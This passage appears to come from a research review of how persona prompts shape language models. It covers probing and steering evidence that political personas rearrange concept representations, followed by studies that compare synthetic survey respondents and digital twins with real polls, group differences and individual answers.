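These studies all look for a place or a direction that corresponds to a viewpoint. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) instead ask whether a persona changes how other concepts relate to one another. Liberals and conservatives disagree about the parties, and they may also differ in what they associate with strength, masculinity or the collective. If a persona prompt brings in those associations, the directions for these concepts should align differently with one another.

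Kozlowski and colleagues told eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican. For comparison, they also ran the models with no instruction and as a helpful AI assistant. They put each of 9,493 common English words into five short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the activations at the end of each prompt to get a representation of the word in each condition.

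Kozlowski and colleagues built 33 axes, each running between two opposites such as bad and good or soft and hard. Each axis is the difference between the activations of two opposing words, averaged over ten such pairs. They rebuilt every axis under each instruction, so the same axis could point in different directions for different personas. A word's position on an axis is the cosine similarity between its activations and the axis.

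The paper's main results come from a layer three quarters of the way through Llama 3.1 8B. With no instruction, a word's position between "conservative" and "liberal" was unrelated to its position between "bad" and "good", with a correlation of 0.02 across the 9,493 words. The helpful-assistant instruction raised this to 0.21. Under the liberal persona, it was 0.75, so words closer to "liberal" were usually closer to "good". The conservative persona reversed the relation, so words closer to "conservative" were usually closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.79.

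The axes themselves also lined up differently. The table shows some of the largest changes in cosine similarity.

| Concepts | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and us (rather than them) | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Liberal and good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Collective and strong | 0.35 | near 0 |
| Hard and good | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Hard and strong | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Hard and conservative | 0.08 | 0.39 |

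The changes in the first two rows are the biggest but also the least surprising, because an instruction to be a liberal Democrat almost implies them. The other rows are more informative because the prompts don't mention hardness or collectives, so the model must have learned these associations in training. These associations also fit earlier research that links conservatism with strictness and liberalism with care.

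### Is the rearrangement political, and does it affect answers?

Most relations between concepts, such as the closeness of "lawyer" and "attorney", stay the same under both personas. To isolate what changes, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the cosine similarity under the conservative persona from the similarity under the liberal one for each of the 528 pairs of axes. For "liberal" and "good", the result is 0.39 − (−0.47) = 0.86. These differences correlated at an average of 0.84 across pairs of the eight models, so models from different developers rearrange their concepts in much the same way.

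The researchers next compared the differences between the models' personas with those in partisan writing. They used word2vec, an older and simpler program that represents words based on the words that appear near them. They trained it separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens from each side. The differences between the liberal and conservative versions had an average correlation of 0.64 with those between the personas.

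The changes therefore resemble real differences in how partisans write. But journalists, podcasters and fundraisers are not typical voters, and a model could match their writing while exaggerating how partisan ordinary Republicans are. Some of the agreement may also come from the 32 of 528 pairs that involve the liberal-conservative axis, where we would expect large differences in the same direction in almost any model or partisan text.

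Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the new relations affect what the model does by steering Llama 3.1 8B along one axis and measuring how its ratings changed on another. For example, they pushed the activations toward "soft" while the model judged whether a word was closer to "good" or "bad". If a persona brings two axes closer together, steering along one should have a larger side effect on the other.

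The test covered 1,056 combinations of axes, each averaged across 1,000 words. The side effects under each persona correlated most strongly with that persona's own cosine similarities, at 0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative one. The correlations fell to 0.44 and 0.57 with the opposite persona's similarities. Differences between the personas in how closely a pair of axes lined up also correlated with differences in the side effects, at 0.69. The rearrangement thus predicts how the model's judgments respond to steering, although these judgments are one-word ratings and not answers to survey questions.

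Political personas also affect probes for truth and morality. Kozlowski and colleagues fitted these probes without a persona, then found that the scores for many disputed statements changed depending on the model's political persona.

### Switching sides during a conversation

A model's representations can also change without an explicit persona prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that separates factually correct answers from incorrect ones. They included examples in which a user had told the model to give the opposite of the true answer to everything, so that the direction would not simply track which answer the model was supposed to give.

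They then fed the model a conversation in which a chatbot gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. On questions about the model's consciousness, the answers on the "factual" side of the direction switched places with those on the other side. Answers to basic science questions hardly moved. In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representations switched back and forth as the model took each side in turn.

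Gemma had not written the first conversation or the argument, but the result was similar when Lampinen and colleagues had the consciousness conversation with it directly. A science fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect. They think this supports the role-play account, because the representations depend more on the role the model is playing than on the content it has read. Representations that reverse at every turn of an argument are hard to explain as a lasting change of belief.

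These results weaken the idea that a direction has one fixed meaning. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. However, they studied only a few conversations, and they measured the main effect after the model had been given an answer to read, so those measurements can't show that the changed representation caused the answer.

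### From a readable viewpoint to an answer

Information that any probe reads from a model's activations may play no part in the model's answer. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right only 64.4% of the time, even though the probe separated the parties well. That figure is not directly comparable with the probe's score, and many tweets contain no political clue, but Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, also leaves open how much these representations contribute to a model's decisions.

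The layers where a probe reads a viewpoint most accurately may not be the ones that most affect the answer. Gurgurov and colleagues found their most accurate probe in layer 30 of 32, but when Kim and colleagues steered only the middle to last layers, the text barely changed. A model's last layers can also override an earlier leaning. Hu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B toward right-wing views and asked it about higher taxes on the rich. Its most likely next word was "negative" until the last two layers, where it became "subject", the start of a reply that the question is subjective.

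Steering gives stronger evidence than reading because it changes the output, but it pushes the activations by a large amount, 15–30% of their overall size in Tam's case. It shows that moving a model along a direction can shift its text to one side, but not that persona prompts work this way. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Tam used a persona prompt when steering. A more direct test would be to give the model a Republican persona, remove the political direction and see whether its survey answers return to the default. The experiment by Kozlowski and colleagues comes closer because they steered the model with the persona prompt in place.

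The choice of models also limits the conclusions. All the political experiments used open models, most with fewer than 10 billion weights. Outside researchers cannot record activations in the strongest commercial systems. Size may well matter, since Lampinen and colleagues found large changes in the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, somewhat weaker ones at 12 billion and little change at 4 billion.

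The personas are just as narrow, since most of the evidence concerns liberals and conservatives in the United States, where opinions on many issues follow party lines unusually closely. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a single line may be a poor description of political opinion in less polarised countries. A Brazilian farmer's views might not correspond to any one direction, and a prompt describing that farmer might rearrange different concepts in the model, or very few.

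### Whether the two accounts conflict

Kozlowski and colleagues present their account as an alternative to the idea that a persona is a direction added to an otherwise fixed set of representations. If a persona prompt added (2, 2) to every activation in the two-number example, the conservative average would become (13, 4) and the liberal average (7, 12), but the difference between them would still be (6, −8). An axis built by subtracting one average from the other would therefore point the same way under every persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, the axes point in different directions under different personas, so at that layer the persona must do more than add the same direction to every activation.

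The accounts are compatible if the shift along a direction comes first. Later layers transform what they receive in ways that depend on the rest of the activations, so a shift along one direction in a middle layer could cause later layers to relate concepts differently. The timing in Llama 3.1 8B fits this. Tam could read party reliably by layer 14, while the persona-specific relations appear about halfway through the 32 layers and grow stronger after that. But Tam's result comes from tweets and the finding about persona-specific relations comes from persona prompts, so the timing only suggests this order.

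Researchers could test this by steering a model without a persona along the political direction in a middle layer, then rebuilding the 33 axes in later layers. If "liberal" lined up with "good", and "collective" with "strong", as they do under the liberal persona, steering along that direction would be enough to rearrange the axes. If the axes stayed where they were, the persona prompt must be changing something that the direction does not capture.

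## Do the answers match those of the groups described?

A persona prompt can lead a model to relate concepts much as partisans do and still produce answers that few partisans would give. Researchers therefore compare the model's answers with those of real people, in the whole population and in each group.

### Silicon samples and an early reply

The idea that a model could stand in for a survey sample goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues. They turned the records of American survey respondents into short life stories and had GPT-3 answer as each person. In some settings, the answers came close to those of the matching groups and varied with people's backgrounds much as real answers do. Argyle and colleagues called this property algorithmic fidelity and the simulated respondents a silicon sample.

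Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, tried the approach on the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. This is harder than an American election because there are many parties and models have much less Czech text to learn from. They described each of 3,880 survey respondents, in Czech, to four OpenAI models. One description was of a 43-year-old man who worked full time, lived in a small municipality and had little interest in politics. It ended with "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:". The models returned the probability that the person had voted at all and, if so, the probability that the vote went to each party.

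Neruda and colleagues multiplied each person's probability of voting by their probability of choosing each party, then added up the results. Suppose one person has a 0.9 probability of voting and a 0.6 probability of choosing party X, and another has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Together they contribute 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6 votes to X out of 1.2 expected votes, so X gets 50%. A simple average of the party probabilities would give 40%, because it counts the likely abstainer as much as the likely voter.

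The simulated totals came close to the official results, and the models also recovered the country's main political blocs. But the training data of all four models ran to October 2023 or later, so it probably included the outcome. Neruda and colleagues therefore also asked the models for the result directly, and for the vote of an unspecified Czech resident. These baselines help show how much the profiles add, but they can't remove the effect of any memorized results from the persona answers.

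Testing personas on an election that hasn't taken place yet avoids this problem. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, simulated a week of polling before the 2026 US House elections. Their personas had biographies and memories of major events, and some also received news. These personas put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 in the average of real polls. Personas with only demographic traits had put the Democrats' margin below the polling average, so the extra detail moved the estimate in the right direction, but 10 points too far.

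*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential reply to Argyle and colleagues. Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and rate how warmly they felt toward various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the synthetic ratings varied less. The researchers also estimated how the ratings depended on traits such as party and age. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of the field, reports that 48% of these estimated relationships differed significantly from the human ones. About a third of those had the opposite sign. Small changes in wording also altered the answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months.

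Studies still disagree on whether the answers match those of the groups described. *Missing the Margins*, by Sen, Lutz and colleagues, reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups and found that 29% reached positive conclusions.

### How accurate are the totals now?

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of digital twins, which are synthetic respondents that each draw on detailed data about one real person. The researchers gave a language model the demographic profile and earlier answers of each member of Pew's survey panel, then had it complete three recent questionnaires as that person. According to Hou and Wang, the share of twins choosing an option differed from the panel's share by about 12 percentage points on average, across nearly 300 questions. Pew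 concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

A 12-point error would be serious for an election poll but might not matter much to someone trying out a draft questionnaire. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical measure, the number of randomly chosen people it would take to estimate the population's answers as accurately as the model does. If a share θₖ of the population would choose option k, a random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, where V = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ). A model with an average squared error of G is therefore as accurate as a random sample of r = V/G people.

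Suppose 60% of the public favours a policy and 40% opposes it, but a model predicts 70% and 30%. Then V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The model is off by 0.1 on both options, so G is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Its prediction is therefore about as accurate as a poll of 0.48/0.02 = 24 randomly chosen people.

Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models, most of which estimated the percentages for a described population instead of answering as individuals. On 961 questions from established surveys, the models' estimates were as accurate as surveying between 6 and 23 people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after all the models had been trained, the range was 7 to 49 people. These polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better. On surveys with mostly African, Latin American or other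 international samples, even the best model was only as accurate as surveying 13 to 17 people.

Memorised results can inflate such scores. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American survey, Claude Fable 5.2 scored the equivalent of 345 people, against 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. Errors were also very uneven, with the worst tenth of questions accounting for half of the best model's squared error. A pollster has no obvious way to tell whether a new question would fall in that tenth.

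Asking a second model doesn't solve this, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all sixteen models gave about as much information as surveying 25 people, barely more than the best model alone.

Generating more synthetic respondents does not help either. Hou and Wang give an example in which 45% of people would say yes but a model says yes with probability 0.5. If a pollster collects 100 synthetic answers and calculates a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true figure 95 times in 100, the interval will contain the true 45% about 81% of the time. With 1,000 answers, this falls to 11%, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

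### Does the persona improve on a plain prompt?

Models' answers without a persona are already somewhat like people's, so we also need to know what the persona adds. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey. Two open models answered the questions once with no persona and once with up to eight traits of a real respondent, such as age, religion and income. The first score measures how often the model's answer matched that respondent's. The second gives partial credit for answers close to the respondent's on an ordered scale.

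| | Exact matches | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, plain prompt | 37.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, persona | 36.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B, plain prompt | 39.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, persona | 39.8% | 62.7% |

Both models did clearly better than guessing, but the personas made no significant difference overall. Scores barely moved on most questions, and the largest changes came from a handful. The personas raised scores for some demographic groups and lowered them for others, with the biggest changes in the smallest groups. For example, Qwen's matches with farm owners rose from 34% to 40%, but the sample contained only four farm owners.

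This result is weaker evidence against personas than it looks. Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The score also counts matches with individuals, which a model can increase by giving everyone the most popular answer. In a group that splits 70/30, always giving the majority answer matches 70% of people. A model that reproduces the split exactly but assigns the answers at random matches only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that, in practice, prompts that improve agreement with individuals can make the response distribution less accurate.

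In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven open models questions that Americans had answered in an earlier Pew survey on economic inequality and an international survey on national identity. For the models they tested without any of the respondent's earlier answers, adding a demographic profile brought the overall distribution of answers 8 to 10 points closer to the real one in total variation distance. But a randomly chosen respondent's profile worked about as well as the respondent's own. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from giving the model some American to answer as, and is little evidence that the model answers well for any particular kind of American.

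### What a correct total can hide

A model can get the total right and still make large errors about groups, as in the earlier case where a model swapped the answers of two equally large groups. The table adds two more imaginary models that also get the total exactly right.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone | Group 1 minus group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |
| Model that reverses the groups | 20% | 80% | 50% | −60 points |
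| Model that compresses the difference | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Model that exaggerates the difference | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |

The first model's errors of −60 points for group 1 and +60 for group 2 cancel when we average them, but they add up when we compare the groups. The error in the difference is the first error minus the second, or −60 − 60 = −120 points. Conversely, a model that overstates support for A by 10 points in both groups gets the difference between them right, even though its total is 10 points too high.

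Pollsters often correct a sample that contains too many people of one kind by giving those people less weight. Hou and Wang show that this can make estimates from a synthetic sample less accurate. In their example, two groups each make up half the population, and 30% of one and 70% of the other say yes, so the true total is 50%. A synthetic sample draws 70% of its members from the first group, and the model overstates both groups' support by 10 points, giving 40% and 80%. The sample's total is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%, close to the true figure. Weighting the two groups equally raises the total to 60%, because the extra members of the first group no longer offset the model's overstatement.

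Comparisons with real respondents show the same pattern. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the survey company Verasight describes having GPT-4o-mini use the demographic traits and party of 1,500 of its respondents to predict their answers to three questions. According to Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (2026), the totals for common political questions came within four points of the human totals. Within subgroups, the error averaged 10 points and reached 30 in the smallest. Some of that error comes from the human data, since a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of a group's views. Verasight also has a commercial interest in surveys of real people, but Pew's results are consistent with its findings.

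### Are differences between groups too large or too small?

Researchers disagree about whether models usually exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. Chapekis and colleagues report in the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that Pew's twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Wang, Shan and Ku found the opposite.

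In their main test, the researchers gave each model eight of a respondent's earlier answers and a 15-item demographic profile. They identified more than 2,500 cases across the two surveys where two groups clearly differed, by at least 5 points, and looked for the same differences in the models' answers. For the typical model, the differences were about a fifth of their real size. On the Pew questions, it reproduced 42% of the differences, missed 55%, and put the groups in the wrong order for the rest.

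To test whether the prompts held too little information, Wang, Shan and Ku also fitted an ordinary statistical model to other panel members' answers and gave it the same inputs. It missed only 19% of the differences. The statistical model had an advantage because it was fitted to answers to the same question, which a pollster asking a new question would not have. But the result shows that the profiles and earlier answers contained much more information about group differences than the language models used.

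How well the language models did depended on what the questions asked about. The table gives results for the Pew questions.

| Topic | Real group differences | Typical language model reproduced | Statistical model reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents' own circumstances, such as debts and savings | 474 | 76% | 92% |
| Respondents' attitudes, such as what government should do | 807 | 22% | 77% |

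Someone's income is a much better guide to whether they own shares than to whether they want the government to reduce inequality. White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. The models did worse on religion. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate retirement income, but in seven models' answers atheists were more likely to say so. Larger models made fewer of these errors, but even the best, including commercial ones, reproduced only about 60% of the differences in the Pew survey.

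### Answering for the label

A model can reproduce some real group differences without making good use of the information it is given about the respondents. Wang, Shan and Ku tested this by shuffling the profiles, so that each person's earlier answers appeared beside someone else's demographic traits. The models' answers reproduced 36% of the real differences on the Pew questions when grouped by the demographic traits in the prompt, and 12% when grouped by the traits of the people who had given the earlier answers.

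People with incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 percentage points more likely to hold shares or similar investments outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. Prompts that named those two incomes produced a gap of 51 points in the typical model's answers. When the researchers sorted the same answers by people's real incomes, the gap was 2 points. The models had based their answers almost entirely on the income named in the prompt, even though they were also given eight of the person's own answers.

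A model can rely on a persona's label when the label is a good predictor of the answer, as income is of share ownership. Otherwise, the model may fall back on an association from its training text. For example, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to regard American ancestry as important for being truly American, but six of the eleven models gave the opposite result. This error is dangerous partly because a researcher might well expect the reversed result and would then have little reason to question it.

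Besides making a poll less accurate, these errors misrepresent the opinions of religious and ethnic groups. Because a synthetic survey doesn't question members of those groups, they have no chance to object.

### How one habit can produce both errors

The Pew study and *Necessary for What?* may conflict less than they seem to. A model that always gave a group's most common answer would exaggerate differences between groups whose majorities disagree and erase differences between groups whose majorities agree. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, the model would show every Democrat supporting it and every Republican opposing it, which turns a difference of 20 points into one of 100. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support it, the model would show everyone supporting it, and the 20-point difference would disappear.

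The two studies also recorded answers differently. Pew had its twins complete questionnaires, whereas Wang, Shan and Ku averaged the probabilities that each model gave to the options. If a model gives one of two options a 60% probability for Democrats and 40% for Republicans, averaging the probabilities gives a difference of 20 points, while recording only the likelier answer gives 100. Pew also used fuller records of its panel members and newer questions. Testing both methods on the same respondents would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. Until then, neither "models exaggerate groups" nor "models flatten groups" is safe as a general rule.

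A simple baseline for judging a model's estimates of group opinion is to give every group the survey's overall result. Bang and colleagues tested this for twenty American groups on 246 questions from a weekly poll. The overall result was as accurate as asking 15 members of the group in question. Eleven GPT and Claude models, which stated percentages for each group, were as accurate as asking between 6 and 27 members, so some did worse than assuming that groups don't differ. For broad groups such as men and women, whose views are close to the average, the overall result was as accurate as asking 179 members, compared with only 34 for the best model.

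There is less evidence from outside the United States, and models tend to do worse there. Hou and Wang describe a 2026 study of economic preferences in 74 countries by Chen and colleagues. The synthetic answers agreed with the human data on 77.8% of associations with demographic traits but on only 48.1% of those with cultural dimensions. Models may therefore reproduce differences between age groups better than differences between national cultures.

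### Too little variety within a group

A model can also get a group's average right and still misrepresent its members. Suppose half of a group rates a politician at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other half at 70, for an average of 50. A model that answers 50 for every member matches the average, but it hides the disagreement and gives an answer that no member gave.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) use "flattening" to mean that a model portrays a group as more uniform than it is. They compared models' free-text replies with those of people who belonged to the groups, and found that naming an identity in the prompt can reduce the variety of the replies. A multiple-choice question can hide this loss because it records the same "oppose" from two people who have nothing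 else in common as from two synthetic respondents who would give the same reason in nearly the same words.

The overall spread of answers does not reveal flattening either. Hou and Wang use a standard formula to split the variance of all answers (the average squared distance from the mean) into the average variance within groups and the variance between the groups' means. Suppose two equally large groups have average ratings of 40 and 60, with a variance of 400 inside each. Both averages are 10 points from the overall mean of 50, so the variance between groups is 10² = 100 and the total is 500. Now suppose a model puts the averages at 28 and 72, with a variance of only 16 inside each group. The variance between groups is 22² = 484, and the total is again 500. The model matches the overall mean and spread, but its groups are farther apart and the ratings within each group vary much less.

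A flattened sample reduces groups to stereotypes, which defeats the aim of distributional pluralism. Conservatives who favour gun control and young people who oppose car-free streets are missing from it, even when it contains the right number of conservatives and young people.

### Is post-training to blame?

One explanation for these errors is that post-training concentrates a model's answers on a single option. This accounts well for the near-universal answers of Pew's twins and the lack of variety within groups. It could also explain why some group differences grow and others vanish, as the example of the two majorities shows.

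If this explanation is right, base models should simulate survey participants better than the assistants built from them. In the comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the largest base model did. The explanation also fits the encouraging results that Argyle and colleagues got from GPT-3, a base model, and the discouraging ones that Bisbee and colleagues got from ChatGPT, an assistant. But those two studies also used different questions and measures, so the contrast between them is only weak evidence.

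More variety isn't enough, because the answers also have to vary in the way the group's do. A model that answers at random gives varied answers, but they don't reflect the group's views. By total variation distance, the base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested did better than an even spread over the options in only about half of their comparisons. Concentration also can't explain why a model would put atheists above Catholics when the survey found the reverse. If the model had the groups in the right order, concentrating its answers might exaggerate or erase the difference, but it would not reverse it. Reversals require wrong information about the groups, or at least a wrong association with their labels.

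### Stating a distribution and acting it out

Another explanation is that models have information about how a group answers but don't reflect it when they answer as its members. The results of Meister and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues fit this explanation, since the percentages that models stated came closer to people's answers than the other methods did.

Newer results support this only in part. Bang and colleagues compared stated percentages with the pooled answers of sixteen simulated people and found that the personas did not consistently do better, which makes them hard to justify when they take sixteen requests instead of one. But the result doesn't show that the personas did much worse, as they had in the earlier studies.

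Stated percentages also allow a cleaner test of how much information the model has about a group, because the model doesn't have to sample or play a role to give them. The best model's statements about a group were still only as accurate as a survey of 27 of its members, so sampling and role-play can't explain all of the error.

Bang and colleagues then found that much of the missing knowledge concerned the public as a whole. When a model was wrong about a group, it was usually wrong about the whole public in the same direction. Suppose a model predicts that 58% of the public and 70% of Democrats support a measure, but the real figure for the public is 50%. The predicted gap of 12 points between Democrats and the public may still be right, and adding it to the real figure gives an estimate of 62% for Democrats.

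With this correction, a group estimate from Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 116 people, up from 27. Putting the real overall result in the prompt and asking again raised this to 163. The weakest of the eleven models rose from 6 to 36, and all eleven then gave better estimates than the overall result alone. The strongest models thus seem quite accurate about how American groups differ from the public, but less accurate about the public's overall opinion.

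These results on group differences are more favourable than those in *Necessary for What?*, where most of the differences vanished. Most of the models in that study were much smaller, and it included many comparisons by religion and ethnic origin, where errors were worst. Bang and colleagues used current frontier models and asked mostly about politics around an American election, where group differences are large and much discussed. Their method also needs the real overall result before the model can estimate any group well, so it can extend a survey of people but can't replace it.

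## Can a persona stand in for a particular person?

A synthetic sample can match a poll even if most of its members give wrong answers, as long as the errors cancel out. Errors can't cancel out this way for a digital twin, because it has to give the answers of one real person.

### Why a shared profile is not enough

People with the same demographic profile often disagree, and a model given only that profile cannot tell them apart. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) measured agreement between pairs of Pew respondents with the same demographic traits. They used Cohen's kappa, a score for agreement beyond chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of questions on which two people agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 70% of questions and chance would produce 40%, κ is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Most pairs scored around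 0.4 to 0.5, with more agreement on guns and family life than on race.

Earlier answers help to tell individuals apart. Hwang and colleagues had text-davinci-003 predict individual respondents' answers. It was right 43% of the time with no personal information and 47% with demographics and ideology. Adding the person's eight most relevant earlier answers raised this to 54%. Those eight answers alone gave 52%, so they were more useful than demographics and ideology together. Using up to 16 earlier answers not chosen for relevance gave only 51%, even with demographics and ideology included.

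### Personas built from interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected far more about each person. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life story, family, work and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

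The researchers then had a model answer as each participant, using different kinds of information. The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and the current one uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the current results for 150 survey questions. The prompts never included the answer to the question being predicted, and the researchers dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Source of the answer | Matches the person's answer |
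|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% |
| Persona from a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Persona from demographics | 60.4% |
| Persona from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Persona from the interview | 69.4% |
| Persona from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic personas did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. This is probably mainly because demographics are a weak predictor of how one person will answer, not because the model used them poorly. Even after Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached only 62.2% with demographics, compared with 75.2% with interviews and surveys.

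Interviews and survey answers worked equally well overall, but interviews were better for questions about work and religion, and survey answers were better for attitudes. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of the interview transcript, and to 68.7% when they replaced it with a bulleted summary. In the interviews, participants directly stated the answers to about one question in ten and said enough to suggest the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

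Several members of the team have since founded companies that sell simulations of people, or hold shares in them, though they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

### How high is the human ceiling?

People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide a persona's accuracy by the person's consistency. On that measure, the interview personas score 69.4/79.5, or 87%, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about the individual. A more informative measure is how far a persona moves from that baseline toward the person's own consistency. The demographic personas cover about 5% of that distance, the interview personas half, and the personas with both kinds of record two thirds.

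A very good digital twin could match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so people's own consistency is not a strict upper limit on a persona's accuracy. For example, someone who wavers between two options and picks A 80% of the time will repeat an earlier answer only 68% of the time, but a persona that always picks A will match them 80% of the time.

### Digital twins on new questions

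Peng, Gui and colleagues report much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They based each twin on one person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

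They calculated accuracy by dividing the average distance between the twin's and the person's answers by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. They also calculated how strongly the twins' answers correlated with people's for each outcome.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
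|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Personas built from a person's full record were not significantly more accurate than those built from demographics, but their answers correlated better with people's actual answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who have similar demographics and rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full-record personas might answer 3 and 5. Each persona is one point off in both cases, but only the full-record personas show which person feels less in control.

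On average, a full twin's answer was also closer to the model's default, the answer it gave with no personal information (17.5% of the scale away), than to the real person's answer (25.2% away). It was closest to the answer from a demographic persona (13.2% away). The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found a small but clear benefit from giving a persona the person's earlier answers. They built personas of Dutch survey panel members from records that ended before 2023 and tested them on later answers. On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of the person's earlier answers plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new question.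 Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because people changed their minds after their records ended.

Jia and colleagues also clustered the people by their answers, did the same for their personas, and compared the two sets of clusters. In almost every setting, they matched no better than chance. A company that used these personas to identify types of customers would probably find types that don't exist among real people.

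### How a profile comes to determine the answer

A model can follow the general pattern of people's answers and still get individual people's answers wrong. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) investigated how this happens. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile listed the person's country, nine facts such as age and health, and how important the person considered each of 21 values, such as tradition or caring for nature. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change, and the researchers compared the models' answers with each person's own.

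They first split the human answers into a part that the profile predicts and a remainder. To do this, they fitted a regression that predicts an answer from the 31 items in the profile, and applied it to people they had left out of the fitting. This gives a typical answer for each profile. Suppose the typical answer to a question about life satisfaction is 6 for a certain profile, and two people who share that profile answer 4 and 8. The profile explains why the answers centre on 6, but not why each differs from 6 by two points. Across the 15 questions, the profile explained 19% of the variance in people's answers. The other 81% reflects everything else, including personal history, passing moods and mistakes in filling in the survey.

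Next, they applied the same method to the models' answers and divided the results by the variance of the human answers, so that all the figures are on one scale.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the profile explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The profile explains two to three times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's, and the unexplained part is less than a third as large. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Random error in the human answers is unlikely to account for the difference. They calculate that such error would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the gap between people and GPT-5-mini.

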